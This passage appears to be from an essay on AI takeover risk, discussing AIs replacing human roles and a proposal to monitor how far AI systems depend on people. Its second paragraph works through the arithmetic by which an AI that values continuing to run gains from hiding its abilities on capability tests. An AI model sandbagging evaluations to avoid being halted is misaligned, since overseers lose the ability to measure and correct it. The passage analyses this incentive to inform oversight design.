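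Intelligence matters indirectly, because a machine can't replace managers, judges or engineers unless it can do what they do. But it only needs to be about as good as they are, as in Karnofsky's scenario. The AIs also don't have to conspire or want power. Patel's automated firms, which win through ordinary competition, could produce the same result while doing what their owners asked. A superintelligence would make people replaceable in more jobs and leave them less time to respond.

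Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people, as well as how capable they are. A rule that halts any sufficiently capable AI gives AIs a reason to hide their abilities. If an AI values continuing to run at 100, and tests would catch it hiding its abilities 30% of the time, it gains by hiding them whenever the loss from hiding them is less than 70. This is true even of an AI that cares about humans, so the concealment wouldn't show which AIs were dangerous. Dependence should be harder to hide, since inspectors can visit power stations and chip factories and count the people working there.
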